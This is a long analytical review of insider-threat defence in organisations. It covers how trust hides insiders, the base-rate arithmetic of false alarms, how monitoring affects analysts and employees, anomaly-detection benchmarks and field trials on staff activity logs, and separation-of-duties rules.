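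His colleagues' suspicions eventually led the company to investigate the engineer. It found that he used two Social Security numbers, and his supervisor discovered that his professional certification was false. The company fired him and hired security consultants to remove his access. Two weeks later, he logged in through accounts he had secretly created in the names of three executives and deleted crucial files from a server the consultants had overlooked. His colleagues had helped expose him, but they could not have known about all his accounts.

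Several people did report concerns about the conduct of Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow. His supervisor in Mexico City recommended that the agency assess him for alcohol abuse when he returned to the United States. Ames had one counselling session and denied having a problem. The medical office did not ask for more information about his drinking, and nobody told his prospective supervisors about the recommendation. Later, he brought his fiancée to agency housing in New York, which endangered the cover of other officers staying there. One of them complained, and another officer reported the matter to senior management. Ames moved to a hotel. He recalled being told he had shown bad judgement, but there is no record of disciplinary action.

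More reporting would not have been enough in that case, because the people who received the reports treated each incident separately and his next supervisors did not learn what the previous ones knew. Together, the drinking and the housing incident gave the agency good reason to look more closely at him, though neither proved espionage.

### Can a team guard itself?

Moore and colleagues say that trust raises morale and productivity, although they don't measure either effect. Trust can also save time. At iAssemble, a shared password let two colleagues work on the project without waiting for anyone to arrange access. In the sabotage cases, people outside the security staff discovered most of the attacks, though usually after the damage was done. A company that made its employees afraid or resentful might lose their help in detecting attacks.

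Catrantzos (2010), in *Tackling the Insider Threat*, argues that a close team whose members can see one another's work protects an organisation better than surveillance by specialists. In this approach, which he calls "No Dark Corners", each member acts like a co-pilot, who watches the same instruments as the pilot and can step in if something goes wrong. New employees never work alone on critical systems, and they stay on after probation only if both their supervisor and teammates want them to.

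The argument rests on a Delphi survey, which questions experts in several rounds while keeping them apart. Catrantzos, a security manager, recruited 12 people with at least 20 years' experience each, including former intelligence officers, fraud investigators and a clinical psychologist. They answered three rounds of questions by email between January and April 2009. After each of the first two rounds, he showed them everyone's answers.

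At first the experts recommended familiar measures, such as random audits, background checks and electronic monitoring, and considered a disgruntled employee the worst threat. When Catrantzos asked them to think like attackers, they realised that these measures would hardly have stopped them. A background check finds nothing on someone with a clean record, and experts with audit experience said that "random" audits are seldom random, so an observant employee can anticipate them. The experts decided that an infiltrator, someone who joins in order to attack, would be more useful to a terrorist than an angry employee, who would be hard to control.

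Experienced people changed their minds, but the survey is evidence only of what 12 people thought. Catrantzos found them through his own professional contacts, and his questions prompted the change. Nobody in the survey tested whether a team organised this way catches more insiders.

Some of Catrantzos's evidence comes from quite different problems. He cites work on public housing and neighbourhood policing, where residents who feel responsible for a place help to keep offenders out. He also cites a hotel company's security director, who reported that losses from armed robbery fell by 84% after the company installed visible cameras. But robbers are usually strangers, and cameras are a form of surveillance. Catrantzos accepts cameras if the team sees them as a way to help a colleague in difficulty, but they still record what that colleague does.

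One of his own experts identified a more serious problem, which is that coworkers are more likely to defend a traitor than to report him if he seems like "just one of the guys". A skilled infiltrator would try to be liked, and winning his teammates' approval during probation would give him even better cover. Close scrutiny during probation would also do little about employees who turn against the organisation later, as Hanssen did.

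These objections apply more to relying on colleagues' opinions of each other than to letting them see each other's work. A co-pilot can notice that the plane is too low however much he likes the pilot. Hanssen had many colleagues nearby, but none of them read the logs that recorded his searches. A team can catch such searches only if someone regularly looks at the records, so teamwork and monitoring are less separate than Catrantzos suggests.

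He recommends trying the approach in one institution and comparing it with a similar one that keeps its traditional methods. Insider attacks are rare enough that both institutions might go years without one, so a practical trial would probably need staged tests, such as having an employee break an access rule to see whether anyone on the team questions it.

In the meantime, the trust trap suggests a simpler remedy, which is to keep checking people however much their managers trust them. Moore and colleagues recommend logging activity across the whole organisation and auditing accounts periodically, with closer monitoring of anyone who raises suspicion. They admit that their case data cannot show how well these measures work. But the logic is sound, because routine checks continue even when managers see no reason for them. If every developer had to hand in a backup each month, the managers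 in the source-code case could have asked for one without suggesting that they distrusted anybody.

Trust hides an insider when people check a colleague less because they have found nothing wrong. Less checking makes problems harder to find, so the lack of findings may only reflect how little they checked.

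## False alarms: the arithmetic, the analysts and the people watched

Routine checks on everyone are one way to avoid the trust trap, but they mean examining thousands of honest employees for every insider, and some of those employees will set off false alarms. In 1999 Stefan Axelsson, then at Chalmers University of Technology, worked out how accurate a detector must be before its alarms are worth answering. He was writing about intruders in computer networks, but his argument applies to detecting anything rare.

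### Two intrusions among a million records

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) imagined a small network with a couple of dozen users and one security officer, who probably has other duties. The computers write about 1,000,000 log records a day. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so 20 records in a million are hostile, a base rate of 0.002%.

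If ten records count as one event, the detector has to classify 100,000 events a day, two of them hostile. Suppose it catches both and wrongly flags one harmless event in 100,000. The officer then gets about one false alarm a day and two true ones, so roughly two-thirds of the alarms are true. If the detector catches 70% of hostile events, which is more realistic, the share falls only to 58%.

If the detector wrongly flags only one harmless event in 1,000, the officer gets 100 false alarms a day. Even if it never misses an intrusion, only about 2% of its alarms are true. Axelsson expected that nobody would care about the alarms at that rate.

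Axelsson concluded that the false positive rate limits a detector far more than the hit rate does, and that a useful detector in this setting needs a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000. He also expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers produce more records while the number of intruders does not grow as quickly.

In the revised version of 2000, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, he compared this requirement with published tests, and the anomaly detectors missed it by a wide margin. He also tried to estimate how many false alarms a person will tolerate. Nobody had run experiments with security staff, so he relied on research into operators of power stations, paper mills and ships, which suggested that most of them lose faith in an alarm system well before half its alarms are false.

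Axelsson admitted that his probabilities were subjective. His result also depends on his choice of ten records as the unit, which suits a quick attack over the network better than an employee who copies files for months and leaves traces in thousands of records. Counting people makes more sense for insiders.

### What 104 investigations cost

In the earlier example of a company with 10,000 employees and five insiders, the base rate is 0.05%, which is 25 times Axelsson's. A detector that flags 80% of the insiders and only 1% of everyone else would be far better than a list of bad moods and quarrels, but it would still produce about 100 false alarms and only 4 true ones. An employee it flags would have just under a 4% chance of being an insider.

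Whether that is good enough depends on how much an investigation costs and how much loss it prevents. Suppose, using invented figures, that catching an insider early saves the company $100,000 on average and each investigation costs $5,000. Catching the four insiders saves $400,000, but the 104 investigations cost $520,000, so the company loses $120,000, not including the cost of the software.

The most the company can afford to spend on each investigation is the precision multiplied by the saving per insider caught, or about $3,850 here. Even if the company also caught the fifth insider, it would lose money, because 105 investigations would cost $525,000 and save $500,000. If the false positive rate fell to 0.1%, the company would carry out about 14 investigations for $70,000 and come out $330,000 ahead.

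Larger losses also change the result. The administrator who destroyed a defence manufacturer's software cost it more than $10 million, enough to pay for 2,000 investigations at $5,000 each. But a company seldom knows in advance whether it has such an insider, and an investigation prevents the full loss only if it happens before the damage.

The calculation also assumes that the company runs the detector only once. If it runs every month and each run flags a fresh 1% of honest staff at random, there are about 1,200 false alarms a year, and more than a tenth of the honest employees come under suspicion at least once, while the number of insiders stays at five. In practice the alarms would probably fall repeatedly on the same people, such as those who work odd hours or handle unusually large files. Fewer people would then come under suspicion, but each of them would suffer more.

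### Waiting for another alarm

One reply to Axelsson is that a company need not act on the first alarm. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies, which set how long to wait after an alarm before acting on it. Waiting is a compromise between acting on every alarm, which ignores the low base rate and is very expensive, and ignoring the alarms, which makes the detector useless. It also allows more evidence to accumulate.

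The paper derives the best waiting time with stochastic dynamic programming, a method for making a series of decisions under uncertainty. Because this optimal rule is often difficult to apply, the paper also offers a "myopic" rule based only on the near future. In simulations, the myopic rule did better than several common policies, including "m-strike" rules, under which the company acts after a fixed number of alarms.

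The staff example shows why a second alarm can help. If the detector examines the 104 flagged employees again, and its errors are independent of those it made the first time, it flags about 3 of the 4 insiders and 1 of the 100 honest employees, which raises precision from 4% to 76%.

That is the best case, because an engineer who sets off an alarm in March by doing a job that involves large downloads will probably set it off again in April. If half of the honest employees who triggered the first alarm also trigger the second, precision reaches only 6%. A different kind of check, such as asking whether anyone had assigned her the files, would help more than repeating the same one.

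Waiting also gives the insider more time. In the financial-services cases, frauds ran for nearly three years on average before employers noticed, so another month of watching would have added comparatively little to the losses. But a saboteur can delete a database in one night. How long to wait therefore depends on what the alarm is about. A company could reasonably block a risky action at once and take longer to decide whether to accuse anybody.

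### How false alarms affect the analyst

Axelsson had to guess how security staff would respond to false alarms. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) reports a test with 52 volunteers at the University of North Carolina Wilmington, recruited through computing mailing lists, two computer security courses and the university's IT security office.

Each volunteer played a junior analyst and judged "impossible travel" alarms, which meant that one account had logins from two places too far apart for anyone to travel between them in the time available. In one example, the logins came from Seattle and Moscow less than two hours apart. These alarms can have innocent causes, such as a virtual private network, which makes a user appear to be somewhere else. The volunteers had a guide with typical travel times and a level of concern for each city. They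 decided whether to pass each alarm to a senior analyst, and nobody told them whether they were right.

The researchers assigned the volunteers to two groups at random. In one group 25 of the 50 alarms were false, and in the other 43 were. The paper calls these shares, 50% and 86%, the "false alarm rate". This differs from the false positive rate, which was only 1% in the company of 10,000 even though 96% of the alarms were false. (Axelsson uses "false alarm rate" in both senses, sometimes on the same page.)

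One volunteer failed an attention check, which left 51. The medians were as follows.

| | 50% of alarms false | 86% of alarms false |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers analysed | 25 | 26 |
| Precision (share of escalated alarms that were true) | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Time to judge all the alarms | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |
| Sensitivity (share of true alarms escalated) | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Share of decisions that were correct | 0.74 | 0.76 |

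The paper describes the second group's precision as 47% lower, but the difference is 47 percentage points, a relative drop of 59%. The paper suggests that people who saw more true alarms learned to recognise them better, or that those who saw few escalated doubtful cases to be safe.

Most of the drop probably occurred because true alarms were rarer in the second group, which lowers precision even when analysts judge equally well. An analyst who escalates 80% of true alarms and 20% of false ones would, given 25 of each, escalate 20 true alarms and 5 false ones, for a precision of 0.80. Given 7 true alarms and 43 false ones, the same analyst would escalate an average of 5.6 true alarms and 8.6 false ones, for a precision of about 0.39. That is close to the second group's median of 0.33 and mean of 0.42. Both groups also made correct decisions about equally often. The experiment therefore gives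 little evidence that the extra false alarms worsened people's judgment, though the second group still sent the senior analyst a much less useful set of cases.

The second group typically took about 40% longer than the first to judge the same number of alarms. This difference is harder to explain by arithmetic. The second group may have been less sure what a true alarm looked like.

The sensitivity result is reassuring but weak. The medians were almost the same, the means were 0.78 and 0.69, and the difference was not statistically significant. With 26 people and seven true alarms each, the experiment could easily have missed a real decline. The volunteers also worked for under an hour, too little time to become as jaded as someone who has dismissed false alarms for a year.

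Earlier research is more worrying. The paper cites Sawyer and Hancock, who found that people became worse at spotting malicious emails as these became rarer. The effect appeared when 99% of the alarms were false. The paper also cites experiments in which people who were told that an alarm system was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time obeyed it about that often. At the company of 10,000, 96% of alarms are false, so an analyst's conditions there would be much closer to those in Sawyer and Hancock's study than to those of the Wilmington volunteers.

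### How monitoring affects employees

A detector can only flag people whose activity it records, so the company monitors everyone to some degree. Two reviews have pooled the research on how electronic monitoring affects employees. Most of that research concerns employers who measure work, for example in call centres, rather than employers looking for spies or saboteurs.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020), an early version of their analysis, combined 73 samples containing 17,512 people. It found a correlation of 0.19 between monitoring and stress, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This correlation was much the same whatever employers monitored and whatever reason they gave. The correlation between monitoring and overall performance was 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero.

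Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance*, combined 70 samples and found similar results: 0.11 for stress, −0.10 for job satisfaction and −0.01 for performance. The reviews draw on much of the same literature, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. They disagree on whether the purpose of monitoring matters. Ravid and colleagues found better performance when employers monitored for safety or record-keeping (0.16) and no improvement when employers gave no purpose (−0.07). Siegel and colleagues compared other purposes and found no clear difference.

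Misconduct is the important outcome for an insider programme. Siegel and colleagues found that monitored employees misbehaved slightly more than unmonitored ones, with a correlation of 0.09 across 11 samples, which would account for less than 1% of the variation in misconduct. Monitoring may not be the cause, because nearly all these samples came from real workplaces, where employers may install monitoring because people are already breaking the rules.

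*Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules* (Thiel, Bonner and colleagues, 2022) describes a survey of more than 100 US employees, in which the monitored ones were more likely to take unapproved breaks, steal office equipment and work slowly on purpose. To test whether monitoring led to rule-breaking rather than the reverse, the researchers gave another 200 employees a series of tasks and a chance to cheat, after telling half of them that they were under electronic surveillance. Those who believed they were being watched cheated more, though the article doesn't say by how much.

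Thiel and colleagues explain this by a shift in responsibility. Monitored participants more often held the person overseeing the surveillance responsible for their own behaviour. They were less likely to cheat when the experimenters treated them fairly, by being respectful and paying the promised reward.

*Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2013) provides strong evidence on the other side. It followed 392 restaurants in five American chains as they adopted software that reported theft by individual servers, such as cancelling a sale after pocketing the customer's cash. The supplier's installation schedule determined when each restaurant got the software, so the researchers could compare restaurants that had it with those still waiting.

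Theft that the software could identify fell by 22%, or $24 a week per restaurant, and revenue rose by about $2,975 a week, or 7%. Pierce and colleagues suggest that servers who could no longer steal worked harder for tips, or that the software had stopped much more theft than it could identify. Most of the improvement came from existing staff changing their behaviour. Servers with a record of theft were more likely to leave, apparently by choice, since few left soon after a report to management.

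The two findings conflict less than they appear to. Thiel and colleagues accept that targeted monitoring can deter a particular offence, such as theft by restaurant workers. The restaurant software also reported only thefts so blatant that servers could not defend them, so honest servers had little reason to fear it. A system that flags unusual behaviour, however, can force honest employees to explain themselves. None of these studies compared accurate with inaccurate monitoring, so the idea that false alarms cause the resentment is still a guess.

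People also differ in how they respond to monitoring. *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes a field experiment that Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues published in 2002, with 768 employees of a US telemarketing company who phoned people to ask for donations. The researchers varied the amount of monitoring, and some callers cheated more when monitored less. But many did not respond to the change, as Innovation Growth Lab reports, and the difference was related to how well employees thought the company treated them.

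Monitoring may also weaken other ways of encouraging honesty. Burbano and Chiles (2021), in *Mitigating Gig and Remote Worker Misconduct*, gave gig workers a task on which they could cheat. Telling workers about the employer's ethics code or its social and environmental commitments reduced misconduct, but the benefit largely disappeared when they were also told they were being monitored.

### Treating people well instead

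Andrew Moore, one of the CERT researchers who described the trust trap, has argued that companies rely too heavily on restricting, watching and punishing staff. *Modeling the Influence of Positive Incentives on Insider Threat Risk Reduction* (Moore, 2017) recommends adding "positive incentives", such as fair pay, supportive supervisors and flexible working. Preventing grievances this way requires no detector, so it raises no false alarms.

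The evidence linking insider misconduct to poor organisational support is thin. Moore's group at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute analysed three well-known insider incidents and found that the insiders felt very little support from their organisations. It then surveyed people who run insider-threat programmes and received 23 responses. Misconduct was less frequent where employees had more support, with a statistically significant slope of −1.04, or about one step down in misconduct for each step up in support. Bad management could explain this pattern, but so could managers treating everyone more harshly after a spate of misconduct.

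Moore also simulated an organisation of about 1,000 people. In the model, 18% of staff are disgruntled, a figure from a Gallup survey, and 1 in 500 disgruntled employees attacks each year, which gives about six incidents in 20 years. If employees become dissatisfied half as fast and recover 50% faster, the number of incidents halves and yearly costs fall from $6 million to $4.5 million.

Only about a tenth of that saving comes from stopping insiders. Moore assumed that each incident costs $1 million, so halving a rate of about 0.3 incidents a year saves roughly $150,000. The rest comes from fewer small offences. He priced these at $500 each and assumed that dissatisfied employees commit them four times as often. He acknowledges that the fall in incidents follows from the model's simple structure. The simulation makes a fair case for good management in general, but a company that wanted only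 protection against sabotage would see a much smaller return. Good treatment would also do little to stop someone who took the job in order to steal.

Honest employees vastly outnumber malicious insiders, so wrongly flagging even a small percentage of honest employees produces more false alarms than there are malicious insiders to catch.

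## Anomaly detection on records of staff activity: benchmarks and field trials

The hit rates and false positive rates in the examples so far were assumptions. Researchers have measured actual rates by testing detectors on a simulated company, on a real company with pretend insiders, and on a real company with one real insider. All these detectors look for anything unusual in the computer activity that many companies already record.

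### From logs to a list of people

A company's computers log who signed in and when, which files they opened or copied, whom they emailed, which websites they visited and whether they plugged in a USB drive. Software turns these entries into daily counts, called features, for each person. *Deep Learning for Unsupervised Insider Threat Detection in Structured Cybersecurity Data Streams* (Tuor, Kaplan and colleagues, 2017) used 408 features, such as the number of files a person copied from removable drives between noon and 6 p.m. Most of these detectors assess user-days, each of which is one person's activity on one day.

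The detector also needs a baseline for normal behavior. Suppose an engineer copies 60 files to a USB drive on a Tuesday evening. That may be far more than she usually copies, but typical of engineers on her team, or of everyone that week because a product is about to ship. Senator, Goldberg and colleagues (2013), in *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity*, compared each person's activity on a given day with the same person's other days, with everyone else's activity that day and with that of the person's group. Comparing people with themselves worked best on their data.

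A user-day gets a higher score the further it departs from normal. A company can investigate every user-day above a threshold, in which case the workload varies, or have analysts check a fixed number of the highest scores each day, say 250. Checking a fixed number keeps the workload steady, but on a day when no insider does anything wrong, all 250 are false alarms.

### Two models of normal work

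Al Tabash and Happa (2018), in *Insider-Threat Detection using Gaussian Mixture Models and Sensitivity Profiles*, fitted a separate statistical model to each employee. It describes every hour by ten counts, including sign-ins, emails exchanged with outsiders and files copied to a USB drive. An employee's hours are not all alike. She may spend some of them mostly on email and others copying files, and at night she does nothing. A Gaussian mixture therefore uses several bell curves, roughly one for each kind of hour, and weights each curve by how common that kind is. The probability of an hour with counts x is:

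p(x) = w₁N₁(x) + w₂N₂(x) + … + wₖNₖ(x)

Each N is a bell curve in ten dimensions, one for each count, and each w is the weight of its curve. The weights add up to 1. To fit the curves, the software starts with a guess, works out how likely each curve is to have produced each past hour, adjusts the curves to match, and repeats until the fit stops improving.

The detector flags an hour if p(x) is very low. It also finds the curve that best fits the hour and flags any count too many standard deviations from that curve's average. In one test case, an insider who was looking for a job exchanged four emails with a competitor in an hour. The model's average was 0.15 emails, with a standard deviation of about 0.35, so four was 11 standard deviations above average. But with a threshold of three standard deviations, two emails would also have set off an alarm, and many honest people occasionally exchange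 two emails with outsiders in an hour.

Tuor and colleagues tested a long short-term memory network, a neural network that can learn from the order of events. It processes an employee's days in sequence and updates a summary each day. From the summary it produces an expected value and a spread for each count. A day's score is the negative logarithm of the probability of its actual counts, so less likely days score higher. In principle, such a model could learn that an accountant copies many files at the end of each month and stop treating this as strange. An analyst can also see which counts contributed most to a score.

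### A simulated company

Real records of insiders are scarce. An employer can collect them only by monitoring its own staff, and privacy and confidentiality rules limit what it can share. Removing identifying details makes the data less useful and still leaves some privacy risk. Many employers also never report the incidents they discover.

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) therefore paid for synthetic data under its Anomaly Detection at Multiple Scales (ADAMS) programme. To generate the data, now known as the CERT dataset, Glasser and Lindauer (*Bridging the Gap*, 2013) simulated the computer logs of a large organisation over 500 days. Each imaginary employee has friends, a manager, interests, personality scores and a level of job satisfaction, and these affect one another. For example, if an employee's friends lose their jobs, his job satisfaction falls and he becomes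 less punctual.

The researchers then added insiders, following scenarios they had developed with counter-intelligence experts. In one scenario, an employee is angry after layoffs shrink his group, and he uploads company documents to Dropbox for his own gain. The logs show his colleagues disappearing from the staff directory, his sign-in times becoming less regular, and the uploads.

The dataset's versions differ greatly in difficulty. Version 4.2 has 70 insiders among 1,000 users, whereas version 6.2 has 5 among 4,000 (Jurišić and Tomičić, 2026). A detector with a hit rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% would therefore have a precision of 87% on version 4.2 but only 10% on version 6.2. The dataset has become the usual stand-in for a real company, so their paper, *The Cert Dataset Decade*, examined 131 machine-learning studies from 2013 to 2025 for methodological biases.

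### Results on the simulated company

Tuor and colleagues used the harder version, 6.2, and set aside the last 98 days for testing. Those days contained about 24 million log entries, of which only 236 were hostile, spread over 20 user-days. Analysts would see 90% of the hostile user-days if they checked the 250 highest-scoring employees each weekday, and all of them if they checked 425.

Checking 250 employees a day instead of nearly 4,000 still leaves analysts with a lot of work. Over the roughly 70 weekdays in the test period, they would review about 17,500 user-days to see 18 hostile ones, or nearly 1,000 for each. The false positive rate is about 6.5%. Tuor and colleagues also assumed that analysts would recognise every hostile user-day they saw.

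The complicated sequence model brought little benefit. Each method's score was the sum of its hit rates at 40 review budgets, from 25 to 1,000 user-days a day, so a perfect detector would score 40. The sequence model scored 35.6, and a simpler network that considered each day by itself scored 35.7. Isolation forest, an established method that looks for data points that are easy to separate from the rest, scored 34.8. With only 20 hostile user-days from at most five insiders, differences this small are almost no evidence of which method is better.

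The researchers also chose each model's settings by how well it ranked known insiders in the first 418 days. A company installing such a system would rarely have known insiders to tune it with.

Al Tabash and Happa used version 4.2. Their detector checked employees every hour and raised an average of 15 false alarms per run, which would add up to 120 in an eight-hour day at a company of 1,000 people. It detected both attacks in the test data, in which two IT administrators followed the same scenario. It missed signs that its ten counts didn't cover, such as a change in the kind of website an employee visited.

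They then ran a feasibility study at Oxford to see whether people could tell real alarms from false ones. Five researchers with experience in threat detection examined one hour of the simulated data, in which the detector had flagged 36 employees and only one was acting as an insider. All five found the insider, but three did so only after the experimenters gave them a further clue that wasn't in the logs. Each researcher ruled out between two and six of the 35 false alarms. These results are encouraging for the display they used, but the researchers had reason to expect an insider, which made their task much easier than an analyst's routine work.

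### Pretend insiders in a real company

The ADAMS programme also obtained records from a real company that has not been named. Monitoring software on the computers of about 5,500 employees recorded roughly 1,000 actions per person per day. A separate "red team" (people who play the attacker in a test) led by CERT wrote scenarios based on known cases. It chose employees whose normal work fit each scenario and added invented hostile actions to their real records. The detection team received the answers only after submitting its results.

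In September 2012, the red team added hostile actions to 98 user-days belonging to 13 employees. Most of these employees were in groups of three that were stealing company information to start a rival firm. Senator and colleagues measured each detector partly by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen hostile user-day above a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

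One general anomaly detector had an AUC of 0.970 that month, while a detector designed for a leader who recruits colleagues to steal had 0.806. But the specialised detector had 9 hostile user-days in its top 50, and the general one had 2. The general detector found more in the top 5,000, with 72 against 48. A high AUC can make a detector look more useful than it is, because AUC covers the whole ranking, while an analyst reads only the top and may need just one good lead to uncover the rest of the group.

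The October results were better for an analyst. *Detecting Unknown Insider Threat Scenarios* (Young, Memory and colleagues, 2014) describes two groups of three insiders whose hostile actions made up only about 0.5% of their activity that month. In the best detector's ranking of about 150,000 user-days, the first from one group came 13th and the first from the other came 17th, so an analyst working down the list would have found both groups quickly.

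But the team knew which detector was best only after seeing the answers, and the best one changed from month to month. *Insider Threat Detection in PRODIGAL* (Goldberg, Young and colleagues, 2017) covers 16 months of tests with 54 inserted cases. The team combined the detectors' scores into a single ranking without using the answers. Its AUC averaged 0.85 and ranged from 0.75 to 0.93, usually close to the best single detector's. The combined ranking also generally beat detectors designed for a particular type of insider, even on cases of roughly that type, although the specialised detectors often ranked a few of the hostile days higher.

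These tests treated all the real employees as honest. Goldberg and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether that was correct, so the tests can't give a true precision or false positive rate.

### One real insider

*Validating an insider threat detection system*, by Agrafiotis, Erola and colleagues at Oxford, tested a detector on a real insider case. A multinational technology company with 16,000 employees had already caught the insider, who had confessed. The researchers examined whether their system would have noticed this person in the company's logs from 2014. They never saw the logs, because the company ran the software behind its own firewall and sent back summary figures.

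The system compared each employee's file activity with a profile of normal behaviour. In its first trial, on data from December, it produced about 4,000 alerts on 3,000 employees. The company's head of security suggested which records mattered, and changes to the features and the statistics cut the alerts to about 2,700. Red alerts, the most serious category, fell from about 1,000 to 297.

The researchers then ran the system on data from September and October, when the insider was active. It produced 129,797 alerts on 4,129 employees, about a quarter of the staff. The insider was among them, but had orange alerts, one level below red. There were 42,420 red alerts, so an analyst who dealt with those first might never have reached the insider.

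The insider did stand out for the variety of alerts, setting off all 12 types on 29 September. No other employee set off so many types in such a short time. Ranking people by the variety of their alerts might therefore have worked well. However, the researchers noticed this pattern when they already knew who the insider was, so the rule needs testing on another case. Many of the 12 types also overlap, so someone who opens far more files than usual will probably set off several at once.

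Agrafiotis and colleagues conclude that their approach can generate "a small number of false-positive alerts". Their figures are hard to reconcile with this unless further analysis removes nearly all the alerts, though they point out that some of the other alerts could have come from insiders the company had never caught.

### Comparing the tests

| Test | Staff | Hostile activity | Caught | Amount to review |
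|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERT version 6.2 (Tuor and colleagues) | 4,000 simulated | 20 user-days, simulated | 90% | 250 user-days a day |
| ADAMS, September 2012, general detector (Senator and colleagues) | 5,500 real | 98 user-days, inserted | 73% | 5,000 user-days a month |
| Oxford field trial (Agrafiotis and colleagues) | 16,000 real | One insider, real | The insider | 129,797 alerts on 4,129 people in two months |

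The ADAMS budget is roughly 250 user-days per working day, similar to Tuor and colleagues'. The ADAMS hit rate is lower, but not dramatically, which suggests that real office activity alone doesn't make these methods fail. The Oxford trial looks far worse, since it falsely flagged about 26% of staff. That comparison is less fair, because the Oxford system used only file logs and reported every alert without ranking the employees. The trial also had only one insider, which is too few to establish a hit rate.

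### Why real offices are harder

Glasser and Lindauer chose most of the settings for their simulated logs without real data to guide them, and the logs were more consistent and "clean" than real ones. They added some errors on purpose, but these didn't match the errors that real monitoring software makes. Tuor and colleagues suspect that this simulated dataset has too few patterns lasting several days for a sequence model to show any advantage. Giving their model each employee's role, department and supervisor made its results worse, perhaps because the simulated staff were simple enough to predict without that information.

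The simulated insiders also lack variety, because the designers wrote each scenario by hand. Glasser and Lindauer say the data can confirm that a detector finds, for example, the heaviest users of USB drives, but not that these users are more likely to be insiders, because the designers decided what insiders do. Newer tools may produce more varied data. Help Net Security's *Why a new AI tool could change how we test insider threat defenses* (2025) describes one, Chimera, which is still at the research stage.

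Real work also changes. At the multinational in the Oxford trial, working hours varied a good deal, and Agrafiotis and colleagues mention research departments where the number of files and emails can change radically over time. They propose basing each profile on the employee's last 30 days and adding a new day only if it looks normal. But if an employee moves to a different project, her new days may all look abnormal and never enter the profile, so the alarms continue. If the system adds every day instead, an insider who starts slowly can get it to treat misconduct as normal.

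Al Tabash and Happa let analysts adjust the detector's sensitivity by hand to account for changes in a person's circumstances. An analyst can lower it for someone who has started a new project, or raise it for someone who has money problems or is about to leave. These adjustments add information that the logs don't contain, but the researchers chose their sizes by judgement and haven't yet tested whether they are right.

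Insiders are hardest to detect when their harmful acts look like their normal work. Young and colleagues note that insiders have to keep doing that work, since neglecting it would also attract attention. In the CERT theft cases, most insiders took material from their own area of work. A log may record that a designer opened 30 drawings, but not whether she needed them for her work.

The ADAMS tests probably understate this problem. The red team added hostile actions to each employee's real work, so its insiders were always busier than they would otherwise have been. In the October case, the detectors picked up a surge in file activity over five days. But a clerk who accepts money to cancel a bill may use the same screen at the same time of day as for any other bill. Each inserted scenario also had to fit within a month, whereas the frauds in the financial-services cases went on for years.

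Anomaly detection measures how far people's work departs from normal, so it can miss insiders who do harm without working differently and flag honest people whose work has changed.

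## Separation of duties among people: formal rules, fraud audits and experiments

Separation of duties can stop a clerk who takes bribes to cancel bills, even if the logs look normal, because the clerk needs a colleague to complete each cancellation. Whether it does depends on how the colleague behaves.

### From two keys to a purchase order

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight principles for designing secure computers. One of them, "separation of privilege", is that a lock needing two keys is safer than a lock needing one, because different people can keep the keys. "No single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is then enough to open it. The paper's examples are bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons that fire only if two people give the command. The principle offers no protection if the keyholders collude.

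In 1987 David Clark and David Wilson applied the idea to business records. Military computer security had concentrated on keeping secrets, but they argued that companies care more about accurate data. *Integrity*, a set of Purdue University lecture slides, summarises their view that even an authorised user should not be able to change records in ways that make the company lose assets. Clark and Wilson therefore treated separation of duties as an important safeguard. *Commercial Security* explains that business records also describe real things, so somebody can count the stock or cash and compare it with the computer's figures.

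Clark and Wilson knew that colluding employees could defeat the rule. They suggested choosing at random who handles each transaction, so that two conspirators could not count on working together.

Static separation of duties bars anyone from holding two conflicting roles, so a clerk who can order goods can never approve an invoice, whoever placed the order. Dynamic separation lets one person hold both roles but not perform both steps on the same item, so a clerk may order goods and approve other people's orders, but not her own.

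A manager can check static separation by reading a list of permissions. Dynamic separation requires a record of who did what to each item, and two clerks can still approve each other's false orders. Nash and Poland described a dynamic policy from commercial practice that the US Defense Department's standard security mechanisms could not enforce by themselves. They also found that a widely used product for protecting financial transactions separated duties sensibly but broke Clark and Wilson's rules.

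### Three clerks and one absence

Suppose a small company has three clerks and handles each purchase in four steps.

| Step | Clerks with permission |
|---|---|
| 1. Order the goods | Ana, Ben |
| 2. Record the delivery | Ben, Carla |
| 3. Approve the invoice | Ana, Carla |
| 4. Release the payment | Ana, Ben |

The company also has three dynamic rules. Whoever orders the goods may not record the delivery or approve the invoice, and whoever approves the invoice may not release the payment. The permissions alone allow 16 ways to assign the steps, and 7 of these obey the rules. For example, Ana can order, Ben can record the delivery, Carla can approve and Ben can pay.

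Now suppose Carla is ill. If Ana orders the goods, nobody can approve the invoice, because Ana may not approve her own order and Ben doesn't have permission to approve invoices. If Ben orders them, nobody can record the delivery. The company cannot complete a purchase without breaking a rule, even though, for each step, someone at work has permission to do it.

The company could give all three clerks permission for every step and rely on the dynamic rules. Any two of them could then finish a purchase, with one ordering and paying while the other records the delivery and approves. If the company made the same rules static, it would need at least four clerks to keep purchasing when any one was absent, because two people would have to be able to order and two others to approve. Dynamic separation saves a salary, but every clerk holds every permission, so a fault in the software that tracks their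 actions could let one of them complete a purchase alone.

### The workflow satisfiability problem

The workflow satisfiability problem is to determine whether people can be assigned to all the steps of a workflow, given their permissions and the rules. A manager can list the possible assignments for three clerks, but with ten steps and 50 employees who may each do any of them, there are 50¹⁰ assignments, or about 98 million billion.

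Qihua Wang and Ninghui Li proved that the problem is NP-complete. Roughly, this means that a proposed assignment is easy to check, but nobody knows a method that quickly finds a valid one in every case.

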